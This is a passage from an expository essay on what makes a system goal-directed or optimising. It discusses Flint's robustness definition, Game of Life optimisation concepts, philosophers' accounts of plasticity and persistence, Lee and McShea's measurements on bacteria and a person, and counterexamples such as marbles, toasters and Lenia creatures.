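Flint insists on analysing the whole physical system, so the state being tested includes the state of the robot's circuits. On that view, a broken robot is a starting point outside the basin, and Kosoy is right that the definition doesn't need the extra clause about perturbations. The clause is still useful to testers. They usually vary one or two convenient quantities and hold the rest of the system fixed, so the basin they describe is only a small part of the full one. Perturbing a running system is one way to explore the rest.

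### Small pushes and distant starts

Even when a perturbed run is exactly a run from a new starting point, the two tests can give very different scores, because they usually use different states.

A ball in an egg carton can recover very well from small pushes without being robust to its starting point. Suppose the carton has twelve hollows and enough friction that the ball settles in whichever hollow someone releases it. If someone then pushes the ball a little way up the side, it rolls back every time. But if the target set is that one hollow, only about one in twelve random starts ends there.

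This is consistent with the equivalence, because the small pushes all leave the ball inside the hollow's basin, while most of the random starts are outside it. Larger pushes make the results of the two tests more similar. Suppose the hollows form a square grid and each one's basin is a square around its lowest point. A ball pushed 0.4 of the distance between neighbouring hollows always returns. A ball pushed 0.6 of the distance in a random direction returns only about a quarter of the time. The result also depends on the target set, because if any hollow counts, the ball passes both tests.

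A system can also reach its target from many starting points but fail to recover from a small push. For example, a long slope might lead down to a shallow ledge at the edge of a cliff. With enough friction, a ball released almost anywhere on the slope will come to rest on the ledge, but a small push will then send it over the cliff. The square-root program has this problem to a lesser degree. It reaches √2 from starts more than 14 above it, but if someone lowers the finished estimate by 1.5, the next run of steps takes it to −√2, because √2 is much closer to one side of its basin than to the other.

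A claim that a system recovers therefore has to specify the size, direction and timing of the perturbations, just as a claim about its starting points has to specify their distribution.

### Perturbations built into the board

In the Game of Life, both tests can use the same kind of object. John Conway devised the game in 1970 as a rule for a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives. All other cells are dead at the next step. The rule never changes and the board is the whole state, so Kosoy's argument applies exactly.

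In 2021, Vika and Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, used this setting to make Flint's idea of robustness precise. Any board is a *pattern*. A pattern p with finitely many live cells represents the agent, and another pattern c, the *context*, represents its surroundings. *Instantiating* p in c means pasting p onto c. A third pattern, the *mask*, determines which cells to overwrite:

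c(p) at a given cell = the value from p if the mask covers that cell, and the value from c otherwise.

By default, the mask covers p's live cells and every cell touching them, so p starts with a margin of dead cells around it.

Let P be a target set of boards and C a set of contexts. Then p is *robust for P within C* if, for every context c in C, the run starting from c(p) reaches a board in P at some step. The *basin of attraction* of p for P is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P. This basin is a set of surroundings, whereas Flint's is a set of states of the whole system. Vika and Kumar leave open how to measure the sizes of C and P.

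Vika and Kumar's main example is the *eater*, a small stable pattern that can absorb a glider and then regain its shape. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the board. If P contains only the board with the eater alone on it, the eater is robust for P within the set of contexts that contain only gliders heading towards it. They compare the eater to Flint's ball in a valley and a lone glider to the satellite, because a glider can be redirected but doesn't return to its old path.

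A commenter pointed out that the gliders in this example have to approach along a particular diagonal, and that the eater's basin also includes many contexts without gliders, since plenty of patterns die out on their own. The post was corrected in response and now says only that the basin includes the contexts with gliders heading for the eater.

The definition treats perturbations as part of the context, with no separate clause for them. To perturb the eater at step 50, one chooses a context in which a glider will hit it then. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* calls this an embedded perturbation. Since such perturbations are set up on the initial board, recovering from them is a form of robustness to starting points.

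The requirement that a run reach P *at some step* can be too easy to meet. If P contains every board that has p in its original place, every pattern is robust for P in every context, because each run starts in P. The post mentions a stricter version that requires the run to stay in P from some step onwards. The two versions agree whenever no board in P leads out of P, as with the eater alone on the board.

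Neither version suits an eater that faces an endless stream of gliders. If P is "eater alone", the run never reaches P, because there is always another glider on the board. If P is "eater intact, whatever else is on the board", the run starts in P but keeps leaving it, because the eater briefly loses its shape each time it absorbs a glider. It would be natural here to require that the run keeps returning to P.

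Two perturbations can be much harder to survive than one. A commenter on the post sketched a pattern that would absorb any single glider by letting its outer wall collapse and then rebuilding the wall. Nobody had built such a pattern, and the commenter expected it to rebuild so slowly that a second glider arriving even a million steps after the first would defeat it.

### What an outside hand could do

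Embedded perturbations can't reproduce everything an experimenter could do by changing cells from outside during a run. When another commenter suggested that the two kinds of perturbation were not fundamentally different, a co-author of the post replied that some external perturbations probably have no embedded equivalent.

The speed limit in the Game of Life supports the author's claim. No pattern can spread into empty space faster than one cell every two steps, adding horizontal and vertical distance together. A glider moves at that speed, so nothing can catch up with it from behind. But an experimenter could change the cells just behind it at any step.

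In 1971, R. Banks showed that some boards can't arise during a run because they have no predecessor, meaning that no board turns into them in one step. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, proved more generally that for every number n, there is a board that can appear after n steps but not after n + 1. They also found a stable pattern with a part that has no predecessor except itself. That part can be on the board at step 10 only if it was there from the start, unless an experimenter draws it in.

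These results matter less for robustness than they might seem to. After the experimenter draws the new pattern, what happens next depends only on the resulting board. If p and its margin are intact, that board is p in a different context. A broad enough set C already includes it, even if no earlier board could have led to it.

The more important omission is damage to p itself. Every run in the definition begins with p complete, so no initial board has p missing a cell or the eater halfway through absorbing a glider. The context can damage p later, but only in ways that a collision can produce, whereas an experimenter could delete any cell at any time.

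Most patterns recover poorly from such changes. The block, a stable square of four live cells, regrows any one cell that is deleted, but it doesn't withstand a single live cell added next to it. *Resilient Life* (Cika, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) perturbed many patterns that maintain or reproduce themselves and found that recovery was rare, although some structural features made it more likely. According to a commenter on Vika and Kumar's post, whether some pattern could recover from a change to any single cell was still an open problem in 2021.

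## Plasticity and persistence measured in living things

Decades before Flint wrote about optimisation, philosophers of biology discussed robustness to starting points and recovery from perturbation, calling them plasticity and persistence. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) illustrates both with a falcon. The falcon shows plasticity because it will head for nearby prey wherever in a field it is released, and persistence because it changes course if the prey bolts.

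Tugby's definition of persistence requires more than Flint's recovery from perturbation. A persistent system must make compensating changes when something disturbs it, and a disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome without those changes. Kosoy's argument doesn't make this requirement redundant, because it concerns only where a perturbed system ends up.

Philosophers set different requirements for goal-directed behaviour. In 1953, Richard Braithwaite treated plasticity as its distinguishing feature. He used the term *variancy* for the range of circumstances in which the behaviour reaches its goal. A variancy is a set of surroundings, like the basin that Vika and Kumar defined for the Game of Life.

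In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff required a goal-directed system to adjust its behaviour to its target, and he defined this by what the system would have done in other circumstances. He later illustrated why with a chicken and a dummy that both peck at a grain. The dummy would peck the same spot wherever the grain lay, but nobody could see this from a single peck.

Ernest Nagel, who wrote on goal-directedness from the 1950s to the 1970s, required a goal-directed system to have both plasticity and persistence. He claimed that it achieves them because its parts respond to changes in one another in ways that correct deviations. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. He added an independence condition, meant to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

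All three wanted to explain goal-directedness without mentioning purposes or intentions. The same account could then cover a kidney, a falcon and a heat-seeking missile.

### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave an earlier account, based on feedback, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They admit that "can interpret" is vague. Their more precise category is purposeful behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which signals from the goal correct the system's errors as it moves. A torpedo that homes in on its target is an example. A clock is not, because it has no final condition to reach, even though it runs in an orderly way.

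A snake striking at a frog behaves purposefully but without continuous feedback. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably can't travel from eye to brain to muscles in time to change it. The snake can hit frogs in many different positions, but if a frog moves after the strike begins, the snake will probably miss. An experimenter who moved the frog only before the strike would find plasticity and overlook the lack of persistence. This is consistent with Kosoy, because a snake in mid-strike is in a different state from one that hasn't struck yet, much as the square-root program with momentum depended on its stored movement.

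Feedback can also make a system miss its target. If a machine that follows a light overshoots, its correction may overshoot further in the other direction, and the swings grow until it misses the light. The square-root program fails in the same way from starting points beyond 22.4. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

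Accounts of goal-directedness are often divided into behavioural ones, which look at what a system does, and mechanistic ones, which look at how it does it. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, the Duke University biologists Lee and McShea (2020) class Braithwaite's and Sommerhoff's accounts as behavioural, and Nagel's account and the feedback account of Rosenblueth and colleagues as mechanistic. The philosopher Richard Taylor had already called the feedback account mechanistic in the title of his reply to it, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. But Rosenblueth and colleagues describe their own method as "behavioristic", meaning that they study how an object's outputs relate to its inputs and leave out its internal structure.

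Both descriptions are partly right. An investigator can move or silence a torpedo's target to find out whether the torpedo relies on the target's sound, without opening the torpedo. But this test shows something about what causes the torpedo's path, which a list of paths from different starting points would not have revealed. Nagel's requirement is harder to check from outside because it concerns how internal parts respond to one another.

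### Two formulas

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and measured the two properties instead. To measure persistence, they divide a path into moves and count how many bring the entity closer to its goal. Let N be the total number of moves, G the number of good ones, and R the probability that an entity moving at random from the same places would make a good move. Then

persistence P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

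An entity that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that always moves towards its goal scores 1. On an open line, half of all random moves are good, so R is 0.5 and the formula becomes 2G/N − 1.

R corrects for movement towards the goal that an entity's surroundings force on it. A bacterium at the edge of a dish with food in the centre tends to move towards the food whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge blocks the other directions. In one corner of Lee and McShea's example grid, every available move leads closer to the goal, so R is 1 and persistence is undefined.

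Plasticity depends on the length of the whole path. For each starting distance, Lee and McShea take the median length of the paths that reach the goal. They plot these medians against starting distance and fit a straight line through the origin. If the slope of the line is S, then

plasticity Q = 1/S.

An entity that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds four centimetres to the path, the score is 0.25.

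This differs from the philosophers' question, which was whether a system reaches its goal from many starting points. Lee and McShea changed the question because, without a barrier or repelling force, a random walker in one or two dimensions eventually reaches any given point and would therefore have an arrival rate of 100% with unlimited time. But the length of its path has no stable relationship to its starting distance, so they use the perfectly direct path as their standard of comparison.

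### Bacteria in a gradient

For their first demonstration, Lee and McShea analysed recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* supplied by Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel between a reservoir of MeAsp, a chemical that attracts them, and a reservoir without it, so the concentration rose steadily along the channel. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again. It tends to swim for longer before tumbling when it is heading towards a higher concentration.

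Lee and McShea used only the bacteria's position along the channel, measured from 0 at the high-concentration end to 1,022 at the other. They recorded it every half-second and discarded tracks shorter than two seconds. This left about 265,000 moves from nine recordings over three days. They divided the channel into eleven bands and calculated persistence for each, with R set to 0.5.

In the nine bands between 100 and 1,000, 51% to 53% of moves were towards the attractant, which gives persistence values between 0.03 and 0.05. The bias was small but appeared in all nine bands on each of the three days. The two end bands gave values of −0.01 and 0.16, which Lee and McShea think are probably artefacts, because tracks that run off the end of the channel are more likely to be cut short and discarded.

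The researchers needed a destination to measure plasticity, but the channel has no natural finishing line, so they set one arbitrarily at 300. They selected the bacteria that started between 300 and 400 and reached the line, then sorted them by starting distance into groups 10 units wide. The slope was 1.40, giving a plasticity of 0.71. With the line at 100 instead, the slope was 1.99 and the plasticity was 0.50.

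### A person looking for heat

The second demonstration involved one person and a metal plate marked with a 17-by-9-unit grid. Lee and McShea hid a heat source beneath the plate and asked the person to find it by touch, using one finger, starting from the centre and moving along the grid lines. They repeated this 40 times with the source in different places, which varied its distance from the fixed starting point.

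On average, the person began to feel the heat 3.9 units from the source. Of the 136 moves that began between one and two units away, 89 (65%) led closer. Random moves from the same points would have led closer 38% of the time, so persistence was (0.654 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.379) ≈ 0.44.

Persistence was lower beyond the reach of the heat but mostly above zero. Lee and McShea suggest that the person avoided the edges of the plate and favoured unexplored areas, which tended to lead towards the source. R does not correct for this. At distances of more than 12 units there were only 38 moves, and persistence ranged from −0.24 to 1.

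| | *E. coli* | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Data for persistence | about 265,000 half-second moves | 917 grid moves in 40 runs |
| Persistence | 0.03 to 0.05 in most of the channel | 0.39 to 0.48 within 4 units of the source; 0.09 to 0.26 from 4 to 12 units |
| Slope of path length against distance | 1.40 or 1.99 | 5.67 |
| Plasticity | 0.71 or 0.50 | 0.18 |

The person's low plasticity partly reflects how Lee and McShea measured it. When the source was far from the centre, the path included a search with no heat to follow, which lengthened it. They also measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in grid steps. Even a perfect searcher would need about 1.41 steps per unit of distance to reach a source lying diagonally from the centre, so it would score only 0.71.

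### One property or two?

Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, because the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity while the person did the reverse. They add that persistence is, in principle, the tendency to move towards the goal from any point. That sounds like robustness to starting points, which plasticity was supposed to measure.

The remark is close to Kosoy's argument, and it holds if the entity's tendencies stay fixed, as Lee and McShea assume. In both experiments, they counted ordinary moves instead of perturbing anything.

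Persistence and plasticity are partly independent because their formulas summarise a path differently. Persistence depends on how many moves go in the right direction, whatever their size, while plasticity depends on how far the entity travels per unit of progress.

In the simplest case, the two scores are equal. Suppose an entity on an open line moves one unit at a time, and each move has the same probability p of taking it towards the goal. Its persistence is 2p − 1. It also gets closer by an average of 2p − 1 units per move, so it needs an average of d/(2p − 1) moves to reach the goal from a distance d. If we use averages instead of medians, the slope is 1/(2p − 1) and the plasticity is also 2p − 1.

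Plasticity and persistence scores can differ when moves vary in size. Lee and McShea imagine one person who works constantly but inefficiently towards a goal, and another who mostly drifts but occasionally makes rapid progress. For example, suppose the first repeatedly takes nine one-metre steps towards the goal and then one seven-metre step away from it. Nine in ten moves are towards the goal, so persistence is 0.8, but 16 metres of travel yield two metres of progress, so plasticity is about 0.13. The second takes four one-metre steps forwards, five one-metre steps back and one 40-metre leap forwards. Half of these moves are towards the goal, so persistence is 0, but plasticity is about 0.8.

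These examples show that the measures can give different results. But both people behave the same way whether they are moved to a new place or start there, so the examples don't show that recovery from perturbation is a different property from robustness to starting points.

The experimental evidence for independence is weaker than the thought experiment. Lee and McShea warn against making much of the comparison between the bacteria and the person, because their tasks were so different. The bacteria's high plasticity, 0.71, is also suspect. Good moves made up 52% of the total, so if good and bad moves had been equally long, plasticity would have been about 0.04. To get 0.71, the good moves would have to be about five and a half times as long as the bad ones, which is implausible when every move lasts half a second.

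A more likely explanation is that Lee and McShea counted only bacteria that reached the line while under observation. The further away a bacterium starts, the more direct its path has to be for it to arrive in time, so we should expect a systematic bias in the slope. Lee and McShea acknowledge that their selection favours short paths, but see no reason to expect this bias. Unbiased random walkers have no tendency towards the goal, but if we watch them for ten steps from each starting distance between 1 and 10 and keep only those that reach it, the medians of their paths give a slope of about 1.18 and a plasticity of 0.85.

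The person's results also give little support to independence. Of the 917 moves, 566 were good, which gives a persistence of 0.23 without the correction for edges and grid lines. This is not far from the plasticity of 0.18.

The person probably also violated the assumption of fixed tendencies. Someone who deliberately tries unexplored parts of the plate remembers where they have been, so moving the finger back to the centre halfway through a run would not have restarted the search.

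### What the scores leave undecided

Lee and McShea designed their measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They deny that the scores can show whether a system is goal-directed, and they offer no threshold, though they don't rule out that someone may find one. A ball that rolled straight to the bottom of a bowl would score 1 on both plasticity and persistence.

The investigator also has to know the goal before calculating anything, since a move is good only relative to a goal. The goal has to be outside the entity, attractive to it and reasonably stable in place and time. This rules out a rabbit fleeing a fox, for example, and makes private goals such as human desires hard to study.

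In the bacterial experiment, the plasticity score depended on the choice of goal. A finishing line at position 300 produced a score like any other, even though nothing in the channel distinguishes that position from those around it. Moving the line to 100 changed the score, although the bacteria were the same. Neither line was the bacteria's goal, but a reader could not have learned that from the scores.

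Identifying what an organism follows also doesn't reveal what it gains by following it. The *E. coli* were following MeAsp, which they can't metabolise and so can't use as food. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright, about freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant. But constant light may not be what benefits them. Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved because of something that varies with light, such as the risk from predators.

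Lee and McShea also argue that goal-directedness comes in degrees, because their scores vary continuously with circumstances. The scores alone don't show this, since a formula that divides one count by another will give intermediate values for almost any system, whether or not the property being measured has a sharp boundary.

The measures work better for comparisons. Lee and McShea suggest comparing two related species of migrating birds, or successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. In these cases the goal is not in dispute, and the investigator can test both systems under similar conditions.

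### How philosophers now see these accounts

Okasha thinks attempts to define goal-directedness in Nagel's way have arguably failed. No version excludes the marble in the bowl, picks out a single goal for each process, and allows for goals that a system never reaches or that don't exist. The basic problem, in his view, is that many different goals are compatible with the same behaviour. He also points out that people often lack persistence. They pursue a goal briefly, then change their minds or give up, and nobody concludes that they had no goal.

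Okasha doubts that the processes on the traditional list belong together. A tadpole becoming a frog and a salmon returning to its native stream both reach an endpoint reliably, but understanding how one works doesn't help explain the other. Psychologists have found that humans tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, so these processes may be grouped together because people see purpose in them.

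Okasha thinks that goal-directedness, if it is real, depends on what happens inside the system. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program guides every goal-directed process. Nagel objected that people judge goal-directedness by watching behaviour, without seeing any program. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses how we recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it one. On this view, plasticity and persistence could be good evidence of goal-directedness without being what makes a process goal-directed.

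Okasha rejects Mayr's program for a different reason: genes respond too much to their surroundings to act as a fixed set of instructions. He prefers the idea that the system has an inner representation of its goal, which need not be conscious. The system can compare this with its actual state and act to reduce the difference.

Robust behaviour does not reliably show that an animal has such representations. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. According to research that Okasha cites, they do this by following a simple rule based on horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they seem to plan the route in advance.

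Tugby has another reason to be sceptical about inner representations, which is that it is hard to see how very simple goal-directed systems could have any. He considers whether facts about what a system *would* do could replace them. On this view, a cat crouching at a mousehole is after a mouse if it would have caught one that appeared. But the cat could be waiting for a mouse even if, at the moment one appeared, its owner would have offered it salmon and it would have lost interest in the mouse. Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help, because a complete list of obstacles would be endless, and defining an obstacle as whatever prevents success makes the claim trivially true.

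Tugby notes that philosophers ran into the same difficulties when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen in certain conditions. Many now treat dispositions as real properties that explain what would happen and can't be reduced to it. He suggests exploring the same approach for goal-directedness. Plasticity and persistence would then be among the symptoms of goal-directedness.

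Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also use the language of dynamical systems, describing goals as temporary attractors in the interaction between an organism's senses and movements. They add a condition about what the behaviour is for, tying these goals to the organism's maintenance of itself. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl has also reached an attractor, but settling there does nothing to maintain the marble.

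## Systems that pass the test without seeming to have goals

A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any point on the sides, and a push only delays it. It therefore passes the tests of plasticity and persistence, though hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Systems that settle into a steady state, such as a pendulum with some friction, generally pass both tests, and they are common. Nagel conceded that if all of them were goal-directed, the label would fit almost every process and no longer distinguish anything.

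Bedau also counts the endless swinging of a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium state, but that pendulum fails the test. If someone pushes it, its swing stays wider or narrower, just as a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. A pendulum or a marble needs friction, or some other way of losing energy, to settle. Real pendulums have friction, so this correction removes few of the examples.

### Toast, fuel and body fat

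Critics of Flint's definition have proposed stranger cases. Bread in a toaster that stays on will end up toasted or burnt, however pale it was and wherever it lies in the slot, so the toaster passes if the target set is "toasted or burnt". It does worse with a narrower target such as golden brown. A toaster set to two minutes adds two minutes of browning to whatever someone puts in, so a slice that goes in golden comes out burnt, and a fresh slice swapped in halfway comes out pale. This is the blind rule "add 1" again, applied to browning, and it looks like an optimiser only to an investigator whose objective is "the darker the better".

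A rocket that burns its engine until the tank is empty passes the test more easily. It ends up with an empty tank wherever it starts and however much fuel it carries, and if someone refuels it in flight, it burns that fuel too. But as with the blind rule, calling an empty tank its goal adds no predictions.

An animal starving in a place without food will end up with almost no body fat, whatever it weighed at the start, and a single meal only delays this. It therefore passes the test for having low body fat as a target, even though it is searching for food, which would have the opposite effect. The test gives the wrong result because none of the starting points includes a source of food. If some starting points put a bush full of berries within reach, the animal would eat and gain fat, so a wider test would reject low body fat as the target.

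Testing a system in a wider range of circumstances doesn't always help. Tugby discusses an example from a paper by the philosopher Ehring, in which a bird of prey tries to kill but systematically misses and only wounds. It would wound its prey in other circumstances too, so its behaviour suggests that wounding is its goal. Tugby compares this to a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would annoy someone nearby, who would tear it apart. Robustness measures only what a system reliably brings about, which can differ from what it is trying to do.

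### A program that always prints 1.414

A program that sets its estimate to 1.414 on every pass through a loop, whatever the estimate was before, finds the square root of two better than Flint's program in almost every respect. From starts between −30 and 30, it always ends within 0.001 of √2, while Flint's program does so only 37% of the time. It improves every start except those already within about 0.0002 of √2 or −√2. If someone overwrites the estimate, the next pass sets it back to 1.414. Flint's program is better only in precision, ending with about 34 bits of optimisation on Yudkowsky's measure, against about 16 for the constant program.

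This program passes the test. The verdict seems wrong because the programmer had to know the square root of two to write the program. The search for the answer happened before the run began, so varying the starting estimate reveals nothing about that search.

A simpler version of the square-root program reads a number, ignores it and prints 1.414. It also gives the right answer for every input, but only because the input doesn't affect what it prints. *The ground of optimization* observes that overwriting a variable in most programs either does harm or has no effect because nothing uses the variable. In the original square-root program, the change does have an effect, but later steps remove it.

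In a comment on *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, a reader imagines two planets falling towards each other twenty light-years from Earth. They will collide whatever people on Earth are doing, so the universe reaches "the planets have collided" from a wide range of starting points. Most of that range comes from differences on Earth that could never have affected the planets. Vika and Kumar had run into the same problem. They originally classed the empty board as an optimising system, because stray cells that can't survive die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew this when they realised that every finite pattern recovers from such cells in its empty areas.

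These cases fail if the test counts only disturbances in Tugby's sense, meaning changes that would have prevented the outcome if the system hadn't compensated. Ignored inputs don't count, and neither does anything that happens on Earth while the planets fall. The marble still passes, because a push up the side would keep it from the bottom if no force brought it back.

### The bottle cap and the liver

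Daniel Filan's bottle cap fails this test, though it is often cited as a false positive. It is a problem for definitions that compare what happens with and without an object, since water stays in a capped bottle much more reliably than in an open one. Varying the starting points avoids this problem because, as Flint pointed out, the water is already in its target set, and any that gets out stays out.

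The bottle does pass the test for another target. If someone shakes it and puts it down, the water always settles at the bottom with a flat surface. Gravity and friction cause this, and the cap doesn't contribute, because the water would settle the same way in an open bottle.

In Filan's other example, the person working to make money, together with the surrounding economy, passes the test for the target "a high bank balance", and few would object to that result. If somebody empties the account, the person may work longer hours but the liver carries on as before, so the test sensibly doesn't count the liver as optimising the balance. Hormones from the pancreas make the liver release glucose when blood sugar falls and store it when blood sugar rises. If the liver optimises anything, blood sugar is a better candidate than money. Flint compares asking which part of a system does the optimising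 to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

### Requiring a small target

Flint's definition already has one safeguard, since it requires the target set to be small compared with the basin. This excludes the capped bottle and another of his examples, a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together but didn't reach that arrangement from a wide range of others. The requirement also counts against the toaster, if "toasted or burnt" covers most of the possible shades of bread.

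The safeguard doesn't exclude the marble, and it favours the program that always returns to 1.414. That program's target is a single number and its basin is every number, so no other system could have a smaller target relative to its basin.

For the rocket, the answer depends on which features the investigator counts. If the investigator looks only at the fuel gauge, the target is one reading out of many. But Flint wants to analyse closed physical systems, and a closed system containing the rocket also contains its exhaust. Exhaust can be arranged in vastly more ways than fuel in a tank, so the target set is larger than the basin and the rocket fails. The same method would disqualify the marble, because friction turns its motion into heat spread over many molecules, and Flint's builders, who turn food into heat while they work. Requiring a small target set can exclude the rocket and keep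 the builders only if the investigator has already decided which features of the system matter.

### Requiring an independent response

Sommerhoff and Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the response to be independent of the disturbance. When someone moves a marble up the side of a bowl, the laws of nature fix the force that brings it back. When someone moves a grain, no law of nature seems to force a chicken to peck at the new spot, and we can imagine one that always pecks to the left of it. Sommerhoff thought a goal-directed system had to match its response to the circumstances without a law guaranteeing the match. This rules out the marble, whose match is guaranteed, as well as the toaster and the constant program, which do the same thing in all circumstances, like Sommerhoff's dummy chicken.

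Nagel's version says that, within limits, the value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others. He didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau works through the possibilities:

| Requirement | What it excludes | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | the marble and a simple pendulum | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature passes |
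| At least two independent forces restore it | the rubber-band pendulum | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces also work in coordination | the magnetic pendulum | The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | all these pendulums | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they balance one against the other |
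| The same, ignoring any balance that the system itself creates | systems balanced by the laws of nature alone | The marble passes, because its balance depends on the bowl |
| The link from disturbance to response is not simple and direct | the marble | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

Nagel himself proposed the version that ignores any balance the system creates, and supported it with the example of the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. As the engine speeds up, weights on the governor's arms swing outwards, which reduces the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can be at any angle at any engine speed, so the link between them comes from the machine's construction. Bedau replies that shattering the bowl breaks the link between a marble's displacement and its return in the same way.

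This reply also weakens Sommerhoff's version. Given the chicken's nervous system, the laws of nature may determine its peck as strictly as they determine the marble's path. A different nervous system would have changed where the beak landed, just as a different bowl would have changed where the marble went.

Requiring a complicated link does not solve the problem either. Bedau describes a steel weight on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber. The result is still a pendulum, and making it more complicated would not give it a goal.

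Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's dynamics will solve the problem. He suggests that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move in the same way, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its movement would benefit the animal. This is a serious challenge to any test based only on trajectories. But benefit seems to be the wrong condition. Tugby mentions a possible weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent people, against its designer's intentions. If it hunted them down and nobody benefited, Bedau's view would imply that it wasn't goal-directed, although its victims would have good reason to treat it as if it were.

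### Requiring a flow of energy

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, accepts that goals are attractors but counts only *far-from-equilibrium attractors*, which are roughly states that last only while energy flows through the system. He argues that this definition accounts for plasticity, persistence and negative feedback without requiring conscious intentions or causes in the future.

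A marble at the bottom of a bowl fails the energy requirement because it needs no energy to stay there. The rocket's empty tank and the finished toast also fail, although both systems use plenty of energy to reach those states. A living cell passes because it decays once its energy supply stops.

Some things without apparent goals also need a constant supply of energy. A candle flame returns to its shape after a draught, and a hurricane can keep its form for days while it draws heat from the sea. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) list a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell as systems that show stable or recurrent behaviour. They conclude that persistence and a return to an attractor are not sufficient for agency. They stress where the standard of success comes from. A thermostat's user sets its target temperature, whereas a cell's processes maintain the organisation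 that makes those processes possible.

In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) object that Heylighen's restriction excludes too much. They study Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being alive or dead. At every step, a cell's value rises or falls according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Some patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they travel across the grid.

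Cool and colleagues hid parts of the grid from four of these creatures. Cells near a hidden region calculated their averages from only the visible cells. They built ten environments, started each creature in the centre facing each of 360 directions, and ran it for 2,000 steps. Three creatures tended to turn away from the hidden regions or skirt their edges, though nobody had designed them to, while the fourth died when it met a hidden region.

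The experimenters then attached a small hidden patch to each point of each creature's body in turn. The creature generally turned away from the side with the patch. It made large turns only when it became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The patches that caused these large turns were close to patches that killed the creature or permanently changed its form.

Cool and colleagues explain the turning in terms of attractors. The creature's shape is an attractor, but its heading isn't part of it, since a creature facing north is as stable as one facing east. After a disturbance, the creature recovers its shape but may not recover its heading. It therefore passes the test if the target set is defined by its shape, but not if it is defined by its course. The attractor alone doesn't explain why the new heading leads away from the hidden region, and Cool and colleagues say that the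 heading could have been different.

Lenia has no obvious energy variable, so Heylighen's condition excludes its creatures however rich their behaviour. This is a counterexample only for people who already think the creatures have goals, and Cool and colleagues say only that the behaviour is "perhaps" goal-directed. But even without that assumption, the condition has a problem, because it can't be applied in the usual way to anything described purely as a computation, including Flint's square-root program. Counting the electricity used by the computer running Lenia wouldn't solve this, because a simulated marble in a simulated bowl would then pass too.

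Cool and colleagues would prefer to place marbles, Lenia creatures and people on a single scale. A system's place would depend on the structure of its attractors, for example how many ways the system can change without leaving them. They have no formula for this and leave open whether one exists.

### Counting kinds of disturbance

Flint already has a scale of this sort, based on how many kinds of disturbance a system survives. He counts the ball in the valley as a weak optimising system, and the same valley with a robot to help the ball over barriers as a stronger one. He sees a continuous range of systems between the two.

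The robot is also easy to break, but breaking it makes the system worse than the plain valley only if the robot then works against gravity, for example because a reversed sign in its code makes it carry the ball to the top. If someone cuts the robot's wires and there is no barrier, the ball still rolls down as it did before.

Flint's scale depends more on the variety of disturbances a system can withstand than on their strength. It has to, because the two falling planets could withstand a far larger push than the robot could but cannot get round an obstacle. Variety is hard to count, though, because a barrier halfway down and a barrier near the bottom could be one kind of disturbance or two. An investigator who wants a particular ranking can define the kinds to produce it.

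The scale also ranks some systems without minds highly. Flint thinks no machine can gather resources as flexibly as a tree, or recover as well from dismemberment. A tree therefore ranks above a robot in those respects, which makes sense if the scale measures robustness but is odd if it is meant to measure how far a system has goals.

### Changing the target

Another proposal is to require what Flint calls retargetability, meaning that a microscopic change could give the system a new target without making it less robust. His vase-moving robot meets this requirement, but a tree does not, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once. A microscopic change will not generally make a ball roll to a different part of a valley either, but a slightly larger change easily can. If a shallow bowl is part of a sphere ten metres in radius, tilting it by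 one degree moves its lowest point by about 17 centimetres.

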